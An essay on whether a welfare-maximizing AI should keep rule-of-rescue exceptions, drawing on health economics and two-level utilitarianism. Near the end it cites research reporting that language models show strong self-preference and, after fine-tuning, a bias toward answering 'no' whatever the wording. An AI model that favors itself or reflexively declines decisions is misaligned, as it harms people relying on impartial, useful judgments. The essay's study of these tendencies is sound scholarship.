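# Trust, Legitimacy and Cooperation as Reasons for a Welfare-Maximizing AI to Honor Rescue Exceptions

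## Rescue exceptions and why a welfare maximizer would reject them

The rule of rescue is the felt duty to save identified people in immediate danger even when the money would do more good elsewhere. Bioethicists and health economists have argued about it since the 1980s, mainly because public health services have fixed budgets, so money spent on one dramatic case can't be spent on less publicized patients. An AI in charge of a hospital budget or a fleet of rescue helicopters would face the same conflict. If it were a welfare maximizer, an agent whose final standard is the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally, it would seem bound to refuse any rescue when the same resources could produce more welfare elsewhere. Some utilitarians answer that such refusals lose more welfare than they gain, because they damage trust, legitimacy and cooperation.

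The mine rescue at Copiapó, in northern Chile, is a standard example of this feeling. On 5 August 2010 a cave-in at the San José mine trapped 33 men about 700 meters underground, and all of them came out alive after 69 days. Epatko (2010), in *Chile's Mine Rescue*, reported that the rescue cost an estimated $10 million to $20 million, or roughly $300,000 to $600,000 a man, and that private donors covered about a third. President Sebastián Piñera said, "Every peso was well spent." Sinclair (2021), in *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, imagines a minister who refuses such a rescue because its cost per year of life is 20 percent above the normal limit for medical treatments, and who plans to extend more lives by spending the money in the health service. Sinclair expects strong public protest, and that seems likely.

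Australia had a smaller version of the experience in January 1997, when the yachtsmen Tony Bullimore and Thierry Dubois capsized during a solo round-the-world race. The Royal Australian Navy's *Search and Rescue* puts their distress beacons some 1,400 nautical miles from Perth. The navy and air force rescued both men. McInerney's *Should Australia have to meet the costs of rescuing competitors* describes the argument about money that followed. Some people wanted the race organizers to pay, others wanted the sailors to carry insurance, and the opposition's defense spokesman complained that these incidents were becoming a regular problem for the budget, but nobody proposed refusing to rescue sailors in the future. In 2013, after another yachtsman had lost his boat, Australia's maritime safety authority confirmed in TIME's *When You’re Stuck in the Antarctic, Who You Gonna Call?* that it did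 not seek to recover costs from survivors.

### The terms of the dispute

The name comes from Jonsen's *Bentham in a box* (1986). Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wanted to settle practical questions by calculating their effects on happiness. Jonsen, an American bioethicist, thought that health planners were unwittingly copying him when they weighed a new machine's effects on mortality against its cost. Jonsen had taken part in such assessments and, according to März, Holm and Schlander (2021) in *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, noticed that decision-makers readily followed the figures when a treatment made life better, but could not bring themselves to refuse a treatment on cost alone when it kept people alive, as the artificial heart did. Jonsen was describing an impulse, and most of the later debate is about whether it is also a sound moral principle.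 A rescue exception turns the impulse into policy by allowing rescues that fail the ordinary cost-effectiveness test. Britain adopted something close to one in 2009, when it relaxed its cost limit for life-extending drugs given to patients with less than two years to live.

Writers on the subject distinguish identified lives from statistical lives. Each of the 33 miners was an identified life, a known person in danger. A statistical life is that of someone who will die unless a risk is reduced, but whom nobody can name in advance. If a drug cuts deaths in a group of 2,000 patients from 100 to 99, it saves a life as surely as the drill at Copiapó did, but neither the doctor nor the survivor will ever learn whose.

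Economists compare such different gains using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in worse health counts for less. If pain and immobility reduce a year to 0.6 of a QALY, a hip replacement that restores full health for ten years yields four QALYs.

Under a fixed budget, money spent on one treatment is unavailable for other care. The displacement rate is the amount of money that must be taken from other care to lose one QALY. The British health department uses £15,000, according to *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*, so a treatment costing £150,000 takes about ten QALYs from other patients. Published estimates from one research group are lower, from about £6,000 to £13,000. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* cautions that such figures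 are modeled averages and that nobody can identify the particular people who lost out, which makes those people statistical lives too.

The rescue premium is the ratio of what a decision-maker pays per unit of welfare in a rescue to what it pays elsewhere. Sinclair cites an estimate that the same budget buys 10 QALYs through kidney dialysis or 1,197 through anti-smoking campaigns. Everyone who needs dialysis gets it, so the premium would be about 120. That figure overstates the premium, because few health services are as cheap per QALY as anti-smoking campaigns. Comparing dialysis with the displacement rate would give a much smaller premium.

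### What a paradigm rescue bundles together

At Copiapó the victims were known, they would die soon without help, a successful rescue promised them full health, and the event was extraordinary. When all of these features are present, people tend to think that cost is beside the point. The feeling weakens when some are missing. A handful of people will certainly die on British roads tomorrow, but no one knows who they will be, so transport officials weigh costs against benefits before they pay for a safer junction. If the danger were the loss of an arm, or if the rescuers could just as well come next month, or if the survivor faced years of poor health, people would start to disagree. And when rescues happen every day, as they do in any intensive care unit, they are soon managed within a budget.

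Most expensive medical treatments have only some of the features of a rescue case. Consider a new cancer drug being assessed by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which medicines the National Health Service should pay for. The disease threatens death, but the committee is deciding for everyone who will ever have it, including people who are still well, rather than for a known person. The drug may add months of life and cure nobody. Such decisions are also common, since NICE recommends around 70 treatments a year. But the drug often has a visible first patient. März and colleagues point out that when the public has seen the faces of the first few sufferers, it may come to think of the whole group, including future members, as identified.

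High prices alone are therefore poor evidence of a rescue exception. NICE's standard limit is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, but it allows up to £100,000 to £300,000 for ultra-rare diseases. NICE justifies the higher limit by the difficulty of developing and testing medicines for very few patients, which would apply even if none of them were in immediate danger.

Rarity is probably the feature that matters most to a welfare maximizer, because it affects who bears the loss. When a navy rescues one yachtsman, each taxpayer loses perhaps a fraction of the price of a restaurant meal. But if a health service with a fixed budget pays for the same kind of treatment week after week, other patients lose care.

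### Why the direct calculation goes against rescue

Tony Hope, a medical ethicist at Oxford, compared two treatments. One is a preventive drug that saves statistical lives at £20,000 per year of life. The other cures identified patients who would otherwise almost certainly die within the year, at £50,000 per year of life. A million pounds buys 50 years of life through prevention and 20 through rescue. A health authority that funds the rescue instead of the prevention, as public pressure may well push it to do, gives up 30 years of life for every million pounds it spends. In general, a rescue that yields Q QALYs at m times the displacement rate takes mQ QALYs from other people, for a net loss of (m − 1)Q. An agent that considers only this net effect will refuse the rescue whenever m is greater than one.

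Even a small premium can cause large losses across a whole health service. Researchers at the University of York and two other universities (2024) estimated that new drugs gave patients in England 3.75 million years of full health (QALYs) between 2000 and 2020, for £75 billion. Spending the same money on existing services could have given 5 million. By that estimate, the health service paid about a third more per QALY than it needed to, and patients lost 1.25 million QALYs. Many of those drugs had nothing to do with rescue, but a rescue premium causes the same kind of loss, which falls on people who never knew they were competing for the money.

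A maximizer could still favor a rescue, because it would count only what the rescue takes from others. Early estimates put the cost of the 1997 operation as high as $10 million, but McInerney puts the additional expense at about $1.5 million, because the crews would have been paid anyway and would have burned much of the fuel in training. The donors at Copiapó might not otherwise have given their share to a clinic. And $600,000 could be a fair price for rescuing a miner who may have decades left to live. A rescue exception therefore matters only when an accurate calculation still comes out against the rescue.

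Hope considered six reasons for paying the premium in such cases and rejected them all. He thought the best was an argument from small risks. People accept tiny chances of death for trivial benefits, as when they cycle along a busy road to buy a newspaper. So they would surely accept a slightly higher risk, through a little less prevention, to save someone facing near-certain death. Hope replied with the example of a trapped miner whose rescue is dangerous. With 1,000 rescuers, each runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying. With a million, the risk to each falls to 1 in 20,000, which many decent people would accept, but about 50 rescuers die to save one man. A health authority that pays a premium is in effect enrolling patients in that rescue party without asking them. Hope also answered the charge of callousness by arguing that the failure of imagination lies with those who can ignore several deaths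 because they cannot picture who will die.

Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, call the rule of rescue "indefensible." They argue that being identifiable comes down to salience, the degree to which someone's need catches the eye. Salience is a fact about the onlooker's psychology, so it gives nobody a better claim to help. They reject two other readings. Being identifiable cannot mean that the rescuer knows who the victim is, since one must pull a drowning stranger out of a pond. Nor can it mean being close by and easy to single out, because the beggars of Calcutta are both, and most people regard helping them as charity rather than a duty. Sinclair adds a case from the British panels that review requests for exceptional treatment. If a panel funded a patient it had met and the service then refused a clinically identical patient it had not met, the second patient would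 be entitled to complain.

Rulli, Millum and Sinclair agree that being identified is no reason in itself to spend more on a person, and one need not be a utilitarian to think so. Rulli and Millum think that always maximizing the good is an error at the opposite extreme, and they would keep an institutional duty of easy rescue, which gives priority to urgent need up to some limit on cost. Sinclair thinks that public feeling responds to something real, namely the badness of dying young, or suddenly and cut off from one's family.

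### The indirect argument

A utilitarian can accept all of that and still defend the exception. Even if identification has no moral weight, people react to it, and their reactions have consequences that a maximizer must count. Richardson and McKie (2000), in *The Rule of Rescue*, stated the condition: the practice is justified on utilitarian grounds if its total social benefits outweigh the welfare forgone by not putting the resources to their best alternative use. The benefit they had in mind was largely a belief. Rescues, as McKie and Richardson wrote in *The rule of rescue* (2003), reinforce people's sense that they live in a community that places great value on life. The argument from trust, legitimacy and cooperation goes a step further, from what people feel to what they then do. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

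1. The agent's refusals become known.
2. People who hear of a refusal infer something from it about the agent and how it would treat them.
3. As a result they trust the agent less, obey it less or cooperate with it less.
4. The welfare lost through this change in behavior exceeds the welfare that the refusals saved.
5. No cheaper remedy would prevent the loss.
6. Therefore a welfare maximizer should keep a rescue exception.

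Publicity is the easiest of these to grant, at least for some refusals, though others go unnoticed. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukemia, died in 1987 after Oregon's Medicaid program had denied him a bone marrow transplant, and television coverage made his case known across the state.

Someone who watches an agent abandon a trapped miner may conclude that it would abandon her as well. But she could also reason that an agent that never pays a premium for rescue keeps more people alive, so her chance of an early death is lower under its care. For this reason, Hope thought that a person choosing between two societies, without knowing who she would be in either, should pick the one without the premium. The indirect argument depends on most people drawing the first conclusion and acting on it, for instance by avoiding doctors or resisting the agent's other decisions.

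If a refusal frees enough money to produce 90 more QALYs than the rescue would have, public anger makes the refusal a mistake only if it causes a loss of more than 90 QALYs. A good explanation might calm people at almost no expense. So might a policy like Rulli and Millum's, under which the agent carries out cheap rescues and declines ruinously expensive ones. The argument's premises also concern the effects of refusals, while its conclusion recommends a standing rule. The usual way to connect them is the philosopher R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism, on which agents should mostly follow simple principles selected beforehand by utilitarian reasoning.

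The writers discussed so far had ministers, doctors and funding committees in mind. The argument keeps the same form when an AI makes the decision, but its factual premises need to be examined again, because people may interpret a machine's refusal differently from a minister's.

Hope had considered a version of the argument himself. A health service that is seen rescuing people might attract more public support and therefore more money, which might eventually let it do more prevention as well as more rescue. He doubted the argument first because the facts were uncertain and would vary with how a service was funded. His second doubt was that, even if the facts were favorable, an authority should perhaps spend its money justly rather than on popular causes. A welfare maximizer can share the first doubt but not the second, because it has to count additional funding, and the lives that the funding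 saves, like any other consequence.

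## How a maximizer can follow a rule it would not choose case by case

The indirect argument supports a rule, and any simple rule in favor of rescue will sometimes require a rescue that lowers total welfare. Imagine an agent that runs a health budget with a displacement rate of £15,000 per QALY. A cave-in has trapped a miner with 30 healthy years ahead of him, and getting him out would cost £1.8 million. The same money would give other patients 120 QALYs, so the rescue would lose 90 QALYs on net. The agent has also counted the trust it would lose by refusing, and that loss is too small to make up the difference.

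A welfare maximizer could still have reasons to go ahead. Utilitarians have long argued about breaking a good rule to get a better result, usually using promises and lies as examples. Some of their answers help the miner more than others.

### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

A standard of rightness is a test of whether an act is right or wrong, while a decision procedure is a way of choosing what to do. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, illustrates how the two can differ with a tennis player obsessed with winning. A coach tells him that he will win more if he becomes absorbed in the game and thinks less about his performance. When he follows this advice, winning is still his goal, and he would give up the new approach if his results got worse, but he no longer thinks about winning while he plays.

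Total welfare can be a goal of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives the usual standard, which is that an act is wrong if some available alternative would have produced more good. But consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have almost never recommended calculating those results before every act.

*The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) gives several reasons for a maximizer to follow rules instead of calculating the best act case by case. People often don't know all their options, what might follow from each, or how likely each outcome is. The time spent finding out can outweigh the benefit, as when someone spends months researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy and meanwhile walks to work, losing 45 minutes a day. People also make mistakes, especially in a hurry, and they tend to favor themselves.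 Finally, if everyone knew that everyone else decided by calculation, they would expect others to rob them or lie to them whenever those others had convinced themselves it was for the best. They would then devote a great deal to protecting themselves and would hardly cooperate.

Only this last reason has much to do with trust. The others concern the agent's own mistakes and would apply even to someone whose neighbors trusted him completely.

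### The archangel and the prole

Hare's *Moral Conflicts* (1978) describes two imaginary beings to explain when people should calculate. His book *Moral Thinking* (1981) discusses them at greater length. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. In a new situation he surveys the consequences of every option and picks the act he could accept no matter whose place he had to take. Hare argued that this method leads to the same choices as utilitarianism. The prole, named after the proles in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, cannot think like this at all and has to get simple principles from other people. Hare thought that everyone resembles both of them to some degree and at different times.

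Hare called the archangel's method critical thinking and the prole's intuitive thinking. People need critical thinking to select their principles and intuitive thinking to apply them under pressure. The best principles are those whose acceptance would bring people's actions closest to what the archangel would choose. To find them, we ask what would happen if real people learned a principle, and weight each good or bad result by how often it would occur. Hare's example was the seat belt, which occasionally traps an unconscious driver in a burning car. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and raise it in 5 percent, it still makes sense to always wear one. By the same reasoning, one miner whose rescue costs £1.8 million is a poor objection to a rule of rescue if most rescues are cheap.

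The principle that would do the most good if people followed it perfectly may not be the best one to teach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* distinguishes a principle's observance utility, the good that comes of acting on it, from its acceptance utility, roughly the good that comes of intending to act on it. A principle that permits adultery when a marriage is ending anyway might have a higher observance utility than a flat ban but a lower acceptance utility, because a Don Juan would easily persuade himself that the marriage was ending.

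None of this automatically supports the rules people already have. Baron (2023), in *Richard M. Hare*, notes that Hare put considerable trust in the rules of a good upbringing, whereas Bentham, Mill and Peter Singer argued against many of their own cultures' rules. Critical thinking could also lead a maximizer to reject the rule of rescue.

Whether a maximizer should follow such a rule depends partly on how well it judges individual cases. Suppose it faces 100 emergencies. In 80 of them a rescue would bring a net gain of 10 QALYs, and in the other 20 a net loss of 20. An agent that always rescues gains 400 QALYs overall. An agent that judges each case separately, and is right about a fraction *a* of both kinds, gains 800*a* − 400(1 − *a*). With perfect judgment that comes to 800, but if *a* is below two-thirds, always rescuing does better. Railton points out that the size of the gains and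 losses matters as well as the number of right decisions. At 75 percent accuracy, the agent that judges each case makes 25 mistakes and the agent that always rescues makes only 20, yet the first gains 100 QALYs more because it avoids most of the harmful rescues.

So human error favors the rule over case-by-case judgment only if the agent has trouble telling good rescues from bad ones. A helicopter crew answering a distress call has that trouble because nobody knows how long the search will last, which is a decent argument for launching. A committee looking at a drug with a list price has much less trouble, so the possibility of error is a weak reason for it to knowingly pay a rescue premium.

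### Three answers about the miner

Hare distinguished the right act from the rational one, which is roughly the act most likely to be right. The right act is whatever the archangel would choose, and he would leave the miner underground. But an agent that can't trust its calculations in a crisis should follow its principles and rescue him. Hare also held that people need critical thinking when their principles conflict, and in a funding decision they nearly always do. The agent has a duty to save a man in danger and a duty to be fair to the patients whose money it would be spending. If it has good figures and time to think, it should override the rule of rescue. The rule therefore protects the miner only to the extent that the agent has reason to doubt its own judgment, which for an AI depends on how closely it resembles the archangel.

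Railton's answer is more favorable to the disposition to rescue, but not to the act. His sophisticated consequentialist is committed to living in whatever way has the best results, but not to any particular way of making decisions. Juan, for example, lives apart from his wife, Linda, and normally sees her every other week. One week she seems depressed, and he makes an extra trip, knowing that the fare could do more good by helping to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that the trip is wrong, but that Juan should have the character that leads him to make it, because if he were less devoted to Linda, he might become cynical and self-centered and do less good over his life.

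On this view, the agent would act wrongly by rescuing the miner, but it might still have been right to become an agent that makes such rescues. It could even know both things at the time. The defense works only if no better disposition is available. An agent that could learn to refuse the £1.8 million rescues, while staying just as prompt and reliable in all the others, ought to learn it. Railton thinks that human beings can refine themselves only so far, and that each refinement has a downside.

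Hooker's rule-consequentialism judges whether an act is wrong by an ideal code rather than by the act's own consequences. As quoted in Woollard (2022), *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, this is the code whose internalization by the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation would have the greatest expected value in well-being, with some priority for the worst off. If the code contains a rule of rescue that covers the miner, saving him is right even though it lowers total welfare.

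There is a limit, because the code also lets people break its other rules to prevent disaster. Woollard argues that what counts as a disaster depends on the rule in question. Preventing one death justifies breaking a promise, but not cutting off someone's legs. The 90 QALYs at stake here are equivalent to three more lives like the miner's, and the patients who would lose them may be dying too. It is unclear whether that loss is disastrous enough to justify breaking a rule of rescue. Woollard doubts that the ideal code would draw sharp lines here, since people would find it hard to learn that a single extra victim makes the difference. Hooker's theory may therefore have no definite answer about the miner.

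It does offer an explanation of why a good code might favor identified people. Woollard proposes two separate duties, one to contribute regularly to people in continuing need and another to make substantial sacrifices when one is personally involved in a crisis. Someone can be personally involved by being nearby, having met the victim or being the only possible rescuer. People already feel a victim's need strongly in these situations, so a rule based on them is easy to learn. But she is discussing what people should give up themselves. In Peter Unger's story, for example, Bob must either let a trolley destroy his uninsured Bugatti, in which he has invested his life savings, or let it kill a child. A health authority that rescues the miner instead gives up other people's treatment.

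### Rule worship and the collapse into calculation

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that a utilitarian who follows a rule in a case like the miner's has forgotten that he adopted the rule to promote welfare. Smart called it "rule worship" when someone keeps a rule despite knowing that breaking it would do more good. Richard Arneson has raised a similar objection to the disaster clause. He asks why, if it is wrong to follow the code into a disaster, it is right to follow it into a near disaster.

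Hare and Railton can largely agree with Smart, because they both judge each act by its own results. Hooker needs a different reply. He defends rule-consequentialism partly by how well it fits people's moral convictions, so he need not begin with a commitment to maximize anything. A welfare maximizer has that commitment by definition, so it can't use his reply. It can use Hooker's code as a decision procedure, but if it accepts his standard of rightness, it is no longer a welfare maximizer.

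David Lyons raised a different difficulty in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). If a rule sometimes does harm, one can improve it by adding an exception for those cases. Someone might start with "rescue anyone in immediate danger", then exclude rescues that cost more than the displacement rate, then restore those whose refusal would lose more through public anger than it saved. If he adds every useful exception, the rule will require a rescue exactly when the rescue maximizes welfare, and he might as well have calculated each case from the start. Hare made the same point and accepted it for the rules of critical thinking, which can be as specific as one likes.

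The usual reply is that the refining has to stop early, because people must learn the rules, predict what others will do under them and rely on the result. Hare asks readers to imagine driving a car while deciding afresh at every moment how to use the wheel and the brake. He also warns against calling moral principles rules of thumb. A navigator can drop a rule of thumb without guilt, whereas people who have properly learned a moral principle feel bad about breaking it, which helps them resist temptation.

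This is a good reply to Lyons. The need for simple rules counts against endless exceptions, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer a rule of rescue to a flat cost limit. A service could choose among at least three short rules: always rescue, rescue up to a published limit above the ordinary one, or apply the ordinary cost limit to everybody. A clerk could easily learn any of these, and a sailor could plan a voyage around any of them. The rule can also contain a somewhat arbitrary figure. Woollard compares speed limits, which are useful because many drivers need a clear line and fair treatment, and a health service with a steady flow of expensive cases is in much the same position.

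The argument from bias can also support a firm rule against paying for rescues. Hare worried that people "cook" their critical thinking to suit themselves, and an official who wants to stay within budget may talk himself into abandoning the miner. But an official with television crews outside his office is more likely to talk himself into paying.

Two considerations favor rescue in particular. First, only a rule of rescue assures people that someone will come for them when they are in danger. A flat cost limit instead assures them that their ordinary care won't be taken away to pay for someone else's emergency. How people respond to each assurance is an empirical question. Second, training people not to rescue could do harm. Nurses and lifeboat crews find it very hard to stand by while someone dies, and those who learned to do it might become worse at the rest of their work. Railton's remarks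 about character apply directly to them.

### Dividing the work between committee and clinic

A health service can get around the training problem by giving the two kinds of thinking to different people. Its committees decide in advance, largely on cost-effectiveness, which drugs to stock, how many ambulances to order and how to train the emergency teams. They are planning for emergencies that haven't happened yet, so the lives they consider are statistical. Doctors and paramedics then use what the committees have provided to treat whoever arrives, without working out whether each patient is worth the money.

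Some patients do better under this division of labor than they would if someone assessed the cost-effectiveness of treating each patient. A committee approves a drug based on its average cost per QALY, and doctors can then prescribe it to anyone who needs it. If the average is £20,000, for example, an old man may receive the drug even though treating him costs £45,000 per QALY. Philosophers who defend the division of labor also think it protects the relationship between doctor and patient, because a patient can forgive a doctor who is bound by a rule much more easily than one who weighed the costs in the emergency room and decided not to treat him.

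Defenders of the separation admit that it is imperfect. Doctors choose generic drugs over branded ones, put off expensive tests and at some point stop trying to resuscitate. They give cost some weight, like a dinner guest who orders what he likes but usually avoids the lobster because someone else is paying. Committees also listen to patient groups, which remind them of the people their decisions affect.

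This is probably the most workable version of the two-level idea, but it protects only people whom existing services can treat. If nobody has bought a drill that can reach the miner, someone has to do the committee's job during the emergency and decide whether to spend £1.8 million on one known man while his family waits. A committee could also set the rescue budget by ordinary cost-effectiveness, with no premium for rescue, and still tell its paramedics never to think about money.

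A health service that wanted to favor rescues openly could give extra weight to the health gained in them and count "rescue-adjusted QALYs." The same philosophers have doubts about this. Suppose a rescue would use resources that could save five lives over a longer period, and the formula just allows it. The formula then implies that people may sacrifice five lives for a rescue but not six. It also assigns a number to the value of expressing common humanity, which they think misrepresents the kind of value it is. They are more tolerant of extra weight for severe or terminal illness when a committee applies it as a general policy, well away from any particular patient.

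A welfare maximizer would not object to the cutoff between five and six, because comparing totals always produces such cutoffs. But it counts everyone equally, so it could give the miner's QALYs extra weight only as an estimate of side effects, such as lost trust. A fixed multiplier would estimate those effects poorly.

### One thought too many

The philosopher Bernard Williams, one of utilitarianism's best-known critics, imagined a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, Williams wrote, he has had "one thought too many." The complaint extends easily to a rescuer who pulls a child out of a well because a rule of rescue maximizes welfare in the long run, and most parents would be grateful to him but a little disturbed by his reason.

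On the two-level view, the extra thought occurs at a different time from the rescue. The rescuer acts out of sympathy or training, but he, or the people who trained him, concluded long before that rescuers with such reactions do more good. Juan likewise visits Linda because he loves her, although he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life morally indefensible. Hare adds that the feelings should survive even when critical thinking goes against them. In the film *The Cruel Sea*, the commander of a British warship drops depth charges among shipwrecked sailors because the submarine beneath them will otherwise escape and sink more ships. He is in anguish, and Hare remarks that we would think worse of him if he were not.

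*The Alienation Objection* describes another utilitarian reply, that concern for particular people can be part of the utilitarian motive. An agent can want to save the miner for the miner's own sake and each of the other patients for theirs. This answers the charge of coldness well enough but gives the agent no reason to put the miner first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Hare reports that Williams rejected the two-level answer because he thought moral dispositions are ways of seeing a situation, not just devices for producing good results. On his view, someone who sees a drowning man as a person he must save can't at the same time regard that reaction as a mere means to the greatest total satisfaction. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think at once about tactics, the aim of victory and the principles he learned in training. The article finds this convincing for rules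 of thumb, which a commander drops when they stop serving his purpose, but not for principles that are supposed to hold firm. That seems right, because a rescuer who remembers why he has the rule will be tempted to check whether the reason applies today. Dividing the labor helps, since a paramedic can do her job without knowing how the committee justified it.

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that the problem goes deeper than motives, because a relationship is partly defined by the conditions that govern it. A man who would drop his friends as soon as the friendship stopped being for the best is an odd sort of friend, even if he treats them warmly until then. The objection has less force against a rescue service, because sailors don't expect friendship from the coastguard, though they do care about the conditions under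 which it would turn back.

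## Which reasons for following rules apply to an AI

Utilitarians give five main reasons for people to follow rules: people have limited time, they have limited information, they are biased toward themselves, they can't learn very complicated principles, and others need to predict what they will do. An AI falls somewhere between a tired official and Hare's archangel, an imagined being with superhuman knowledge and reasoning and no bias toward itself. Some of these reasons are therefore much weaker for an AI than for a person, while others may be somewhat stronger.

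### Time, information and complicated principles

Lack of time is a much weaker reason for an AI to follow rules than for a person. A model could compare a £1.8 million rescue with every other use of the money in less time than it takes to call the drilling company. Surveying the mine may still take days, but the calculation would not add to the delay.

Lack of information is harder for an AI to overcome. An AI can keep track of the price and average benefit of every treatment in a health service, which no committee member can do. But it can't know how long a search in the Southern Ocean will last, or how much trust it would lose by refusing a rescue, because that loss depends on how millions of people would react to a kind of refusal with few precedents. This ignorance doesn't automatically favor a rule, since whoever chooses the rule has to guess at the same reactions. But a rule makes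 the guess easier to check, because people react to one known practice.

An AI can learn complicated principles almost as easily as simple ones, since copying a rule with 400 exceptions to another server is no harder than copying a rule with none. This revives Lyons's objection about endless exceptions, because the usual reply relied on the limits of what people can learn. An AI could keep refining its rule of rescue until it required only the rescues that maximize welfare. The only reason to keep the rule short may be that patients, sailors and auditors have to understand it.

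### Corrupted hardware

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued that human bias is a reason to follow rules. He thought people had evolved to seek power in the sincere belief that they would use it for everyone's benefit, and then to use it for their own. A revolutionary's feeling that the tribe would be better off with him in charge is therefore poor evidence that it would be. Yudkowsky called this running on "corrupted hardware." He proposed a rule against cheating to seize power, even when cheating would benefit the tribe. If the rule covered only cases where cheating *seemed* to benefit the tribe, people would exempt themselves by insisting that in their case it really did.

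Yudkowsky applied the same idea to the thought experiment of pushing one person in front of a train to save five. He argued that a human could refuse to push because people can never be as sure of the facts as the story requires. He admitted that this looked like a dodge, since every legal system has to accept jailing some innocent people in order to jail the guilty. But he would not recommend the same rule to a society of well-calibrated AIs, whose confidence matched how often they were right. He regarded corruption by power as a specific biological adaptation that would not appear by itself in a well-designed AI.

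Yudkowsky also imagined minds that make the opposite error and overestimate how much their self-serving acts harm others. They might refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen, and they would need a rule requiring them to look after themselves. So his argument supports whichever rule corrects the agent's actual error, and gives no special support to a rule of rescue.

Today's language models also differ from the AI he had in mind. They learn from human writing and then from human ratings of their answers, so they can pick up human biases without sharing human genes. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes something like favoritism toward oneself. Without a cue about their identity, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both identified themselves as Claude 2.0. Once the researchers told models their true identities, the models showed large preferences for their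 own names in association tests. Favoring a name in a test is far from diverting a rescue budget, but the result means nobody can assume an AI is impartial just because it never evolved.

### Being predictable

Other people's need to predict what an agent will do is still a reason for an AI to follow rules, and it may well be a stronger reason than it is for a human. People usually predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works less well with a machine. Better judgment can even make an AI harder to predict. If it weighs hundreds of considerations that a sailor has never thought of, he will find it hard to guess whether it would send a ship for him.

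Unlike a minister, an AI can be copied, so the sailor could instead describe his voyage to a copy of the model and ask what it would do if he capsized. This would help him only if the model gave the same answer when the coastguard described the same emergency in different words.

Yudkowsky also mentioned that people may learn from the example of a single AI living among them. Nurses who watched a machine decline rescues all day might become more willing to decline them too. He expected a good AI to count such effects when judging a case, so he didn't treat them as a reason to stop judging cases.

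### How few mistakes an AI has to make

An invented example shows how error and unpredictability combine. Suppose a rescue rule yields an average of 8 units of welfare per case, including cases in which it requires a wasteful rescue. An agent that judges each case separately gains 10 units when it judges correctly and loses 20 when it errs. If its error rate is *e*, it averages 10(1 − *e*) − 20*e*, or 10 − 30*e*. The rule therefore does better only when *e* is above one-fifteenth, about 6.7 percent.

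The unpredictability of judging each case may also reduce welfare, for instance because people take expensive precautions against being abandoned. Following the rule is then better if this loss is greater than 2 − 30*e* units per case.

| Error rate | Average from judging each case | Cost of unpredictability above which the rule wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 3% | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 0.5 |
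| 6.7% | 8.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 7.0 | none needed |

In the earlier example of 100 emergencies, the agent could be wrong a third of the time before the rule became the better choice. The threshold is lower here because perfect judgment improves on the rule by only 2 units, while each mistake is 30 units worse than a correct decision. Rules are most useful when they are already nearly right and mistakes do great harm.

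As an AI's error rate approaches zero, the justification for the rule depends entirely on the 2 units. A utilitarian who defends rescue exceptions by pointing to the mistakes of present models will therefore have a weaker case as models improve. An appeal to people's need for predictability avoids this problem, but the utilitarian must then show that unpredictability does enough harm to justify the exceptions.

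### How often current models go wrong

No one has measured how often a model errs when deciding on rescues, and moral questions seldom have agreed answers to check against. Researchers can more easily check whether a model gives the same verdict when they reword a question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and nine of the dilemmas set a person's own interests against the group's (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The models were more altruistic than people in those nine. In the other 13, which included assisted suicide and whistleblowing, they favored inaction more strongly than people did.

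Further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, found that most of the models also leaned toward answering "no" however the question was worded. A model with this habit might say no when asked whether to launch a rescue, and also when asked whether to leave the miner where he was. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the difference between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models. The figures come from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

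These gaps give a rough minimum for the error rate. Unless the two options are equally good, only one verdict can be right. At best, a model is always right under one wording and its error rate under the other equals the gap, so its average error rate is at least half the gap. For these models, that minimum is between about 5 and 17 percent, a range that includes the invented example's threshold of 6.7 percent. The true rate could be much higher, because a model can also be wrong under both wordings. But these models are now old and the dilemmas were about roommates and family dogs, so the figures may not apply to newer models or to rescues.

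Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in the reasoning of three small models. They wrote four scenarios and, for each of three moral theories, three versions of a question that appealed to the theory without naming it. They translated the answers into logical statements and compared them in pairs. Their most striking result is a contradiction rate of 78 percent, but that is seven of nine pairs, all about whether to lie to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband.

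In another of their scenarios, which is closer to the dispute about rescue, a hospital director can pay for either the palliative care of ten dying children or a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year. Across all three theories, six of the 27 pairs of answers conflicted. Five of the six came from Llama-3.1-8B and none from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest of the three models. These numbers are small, and the researchers counted some fairly loose mismatches as contradictions. In one pair, the first answer was that the morality of the lie depended on motives and consequences and the second was that one ought to weigh honesty against harm, though most people would accept both.

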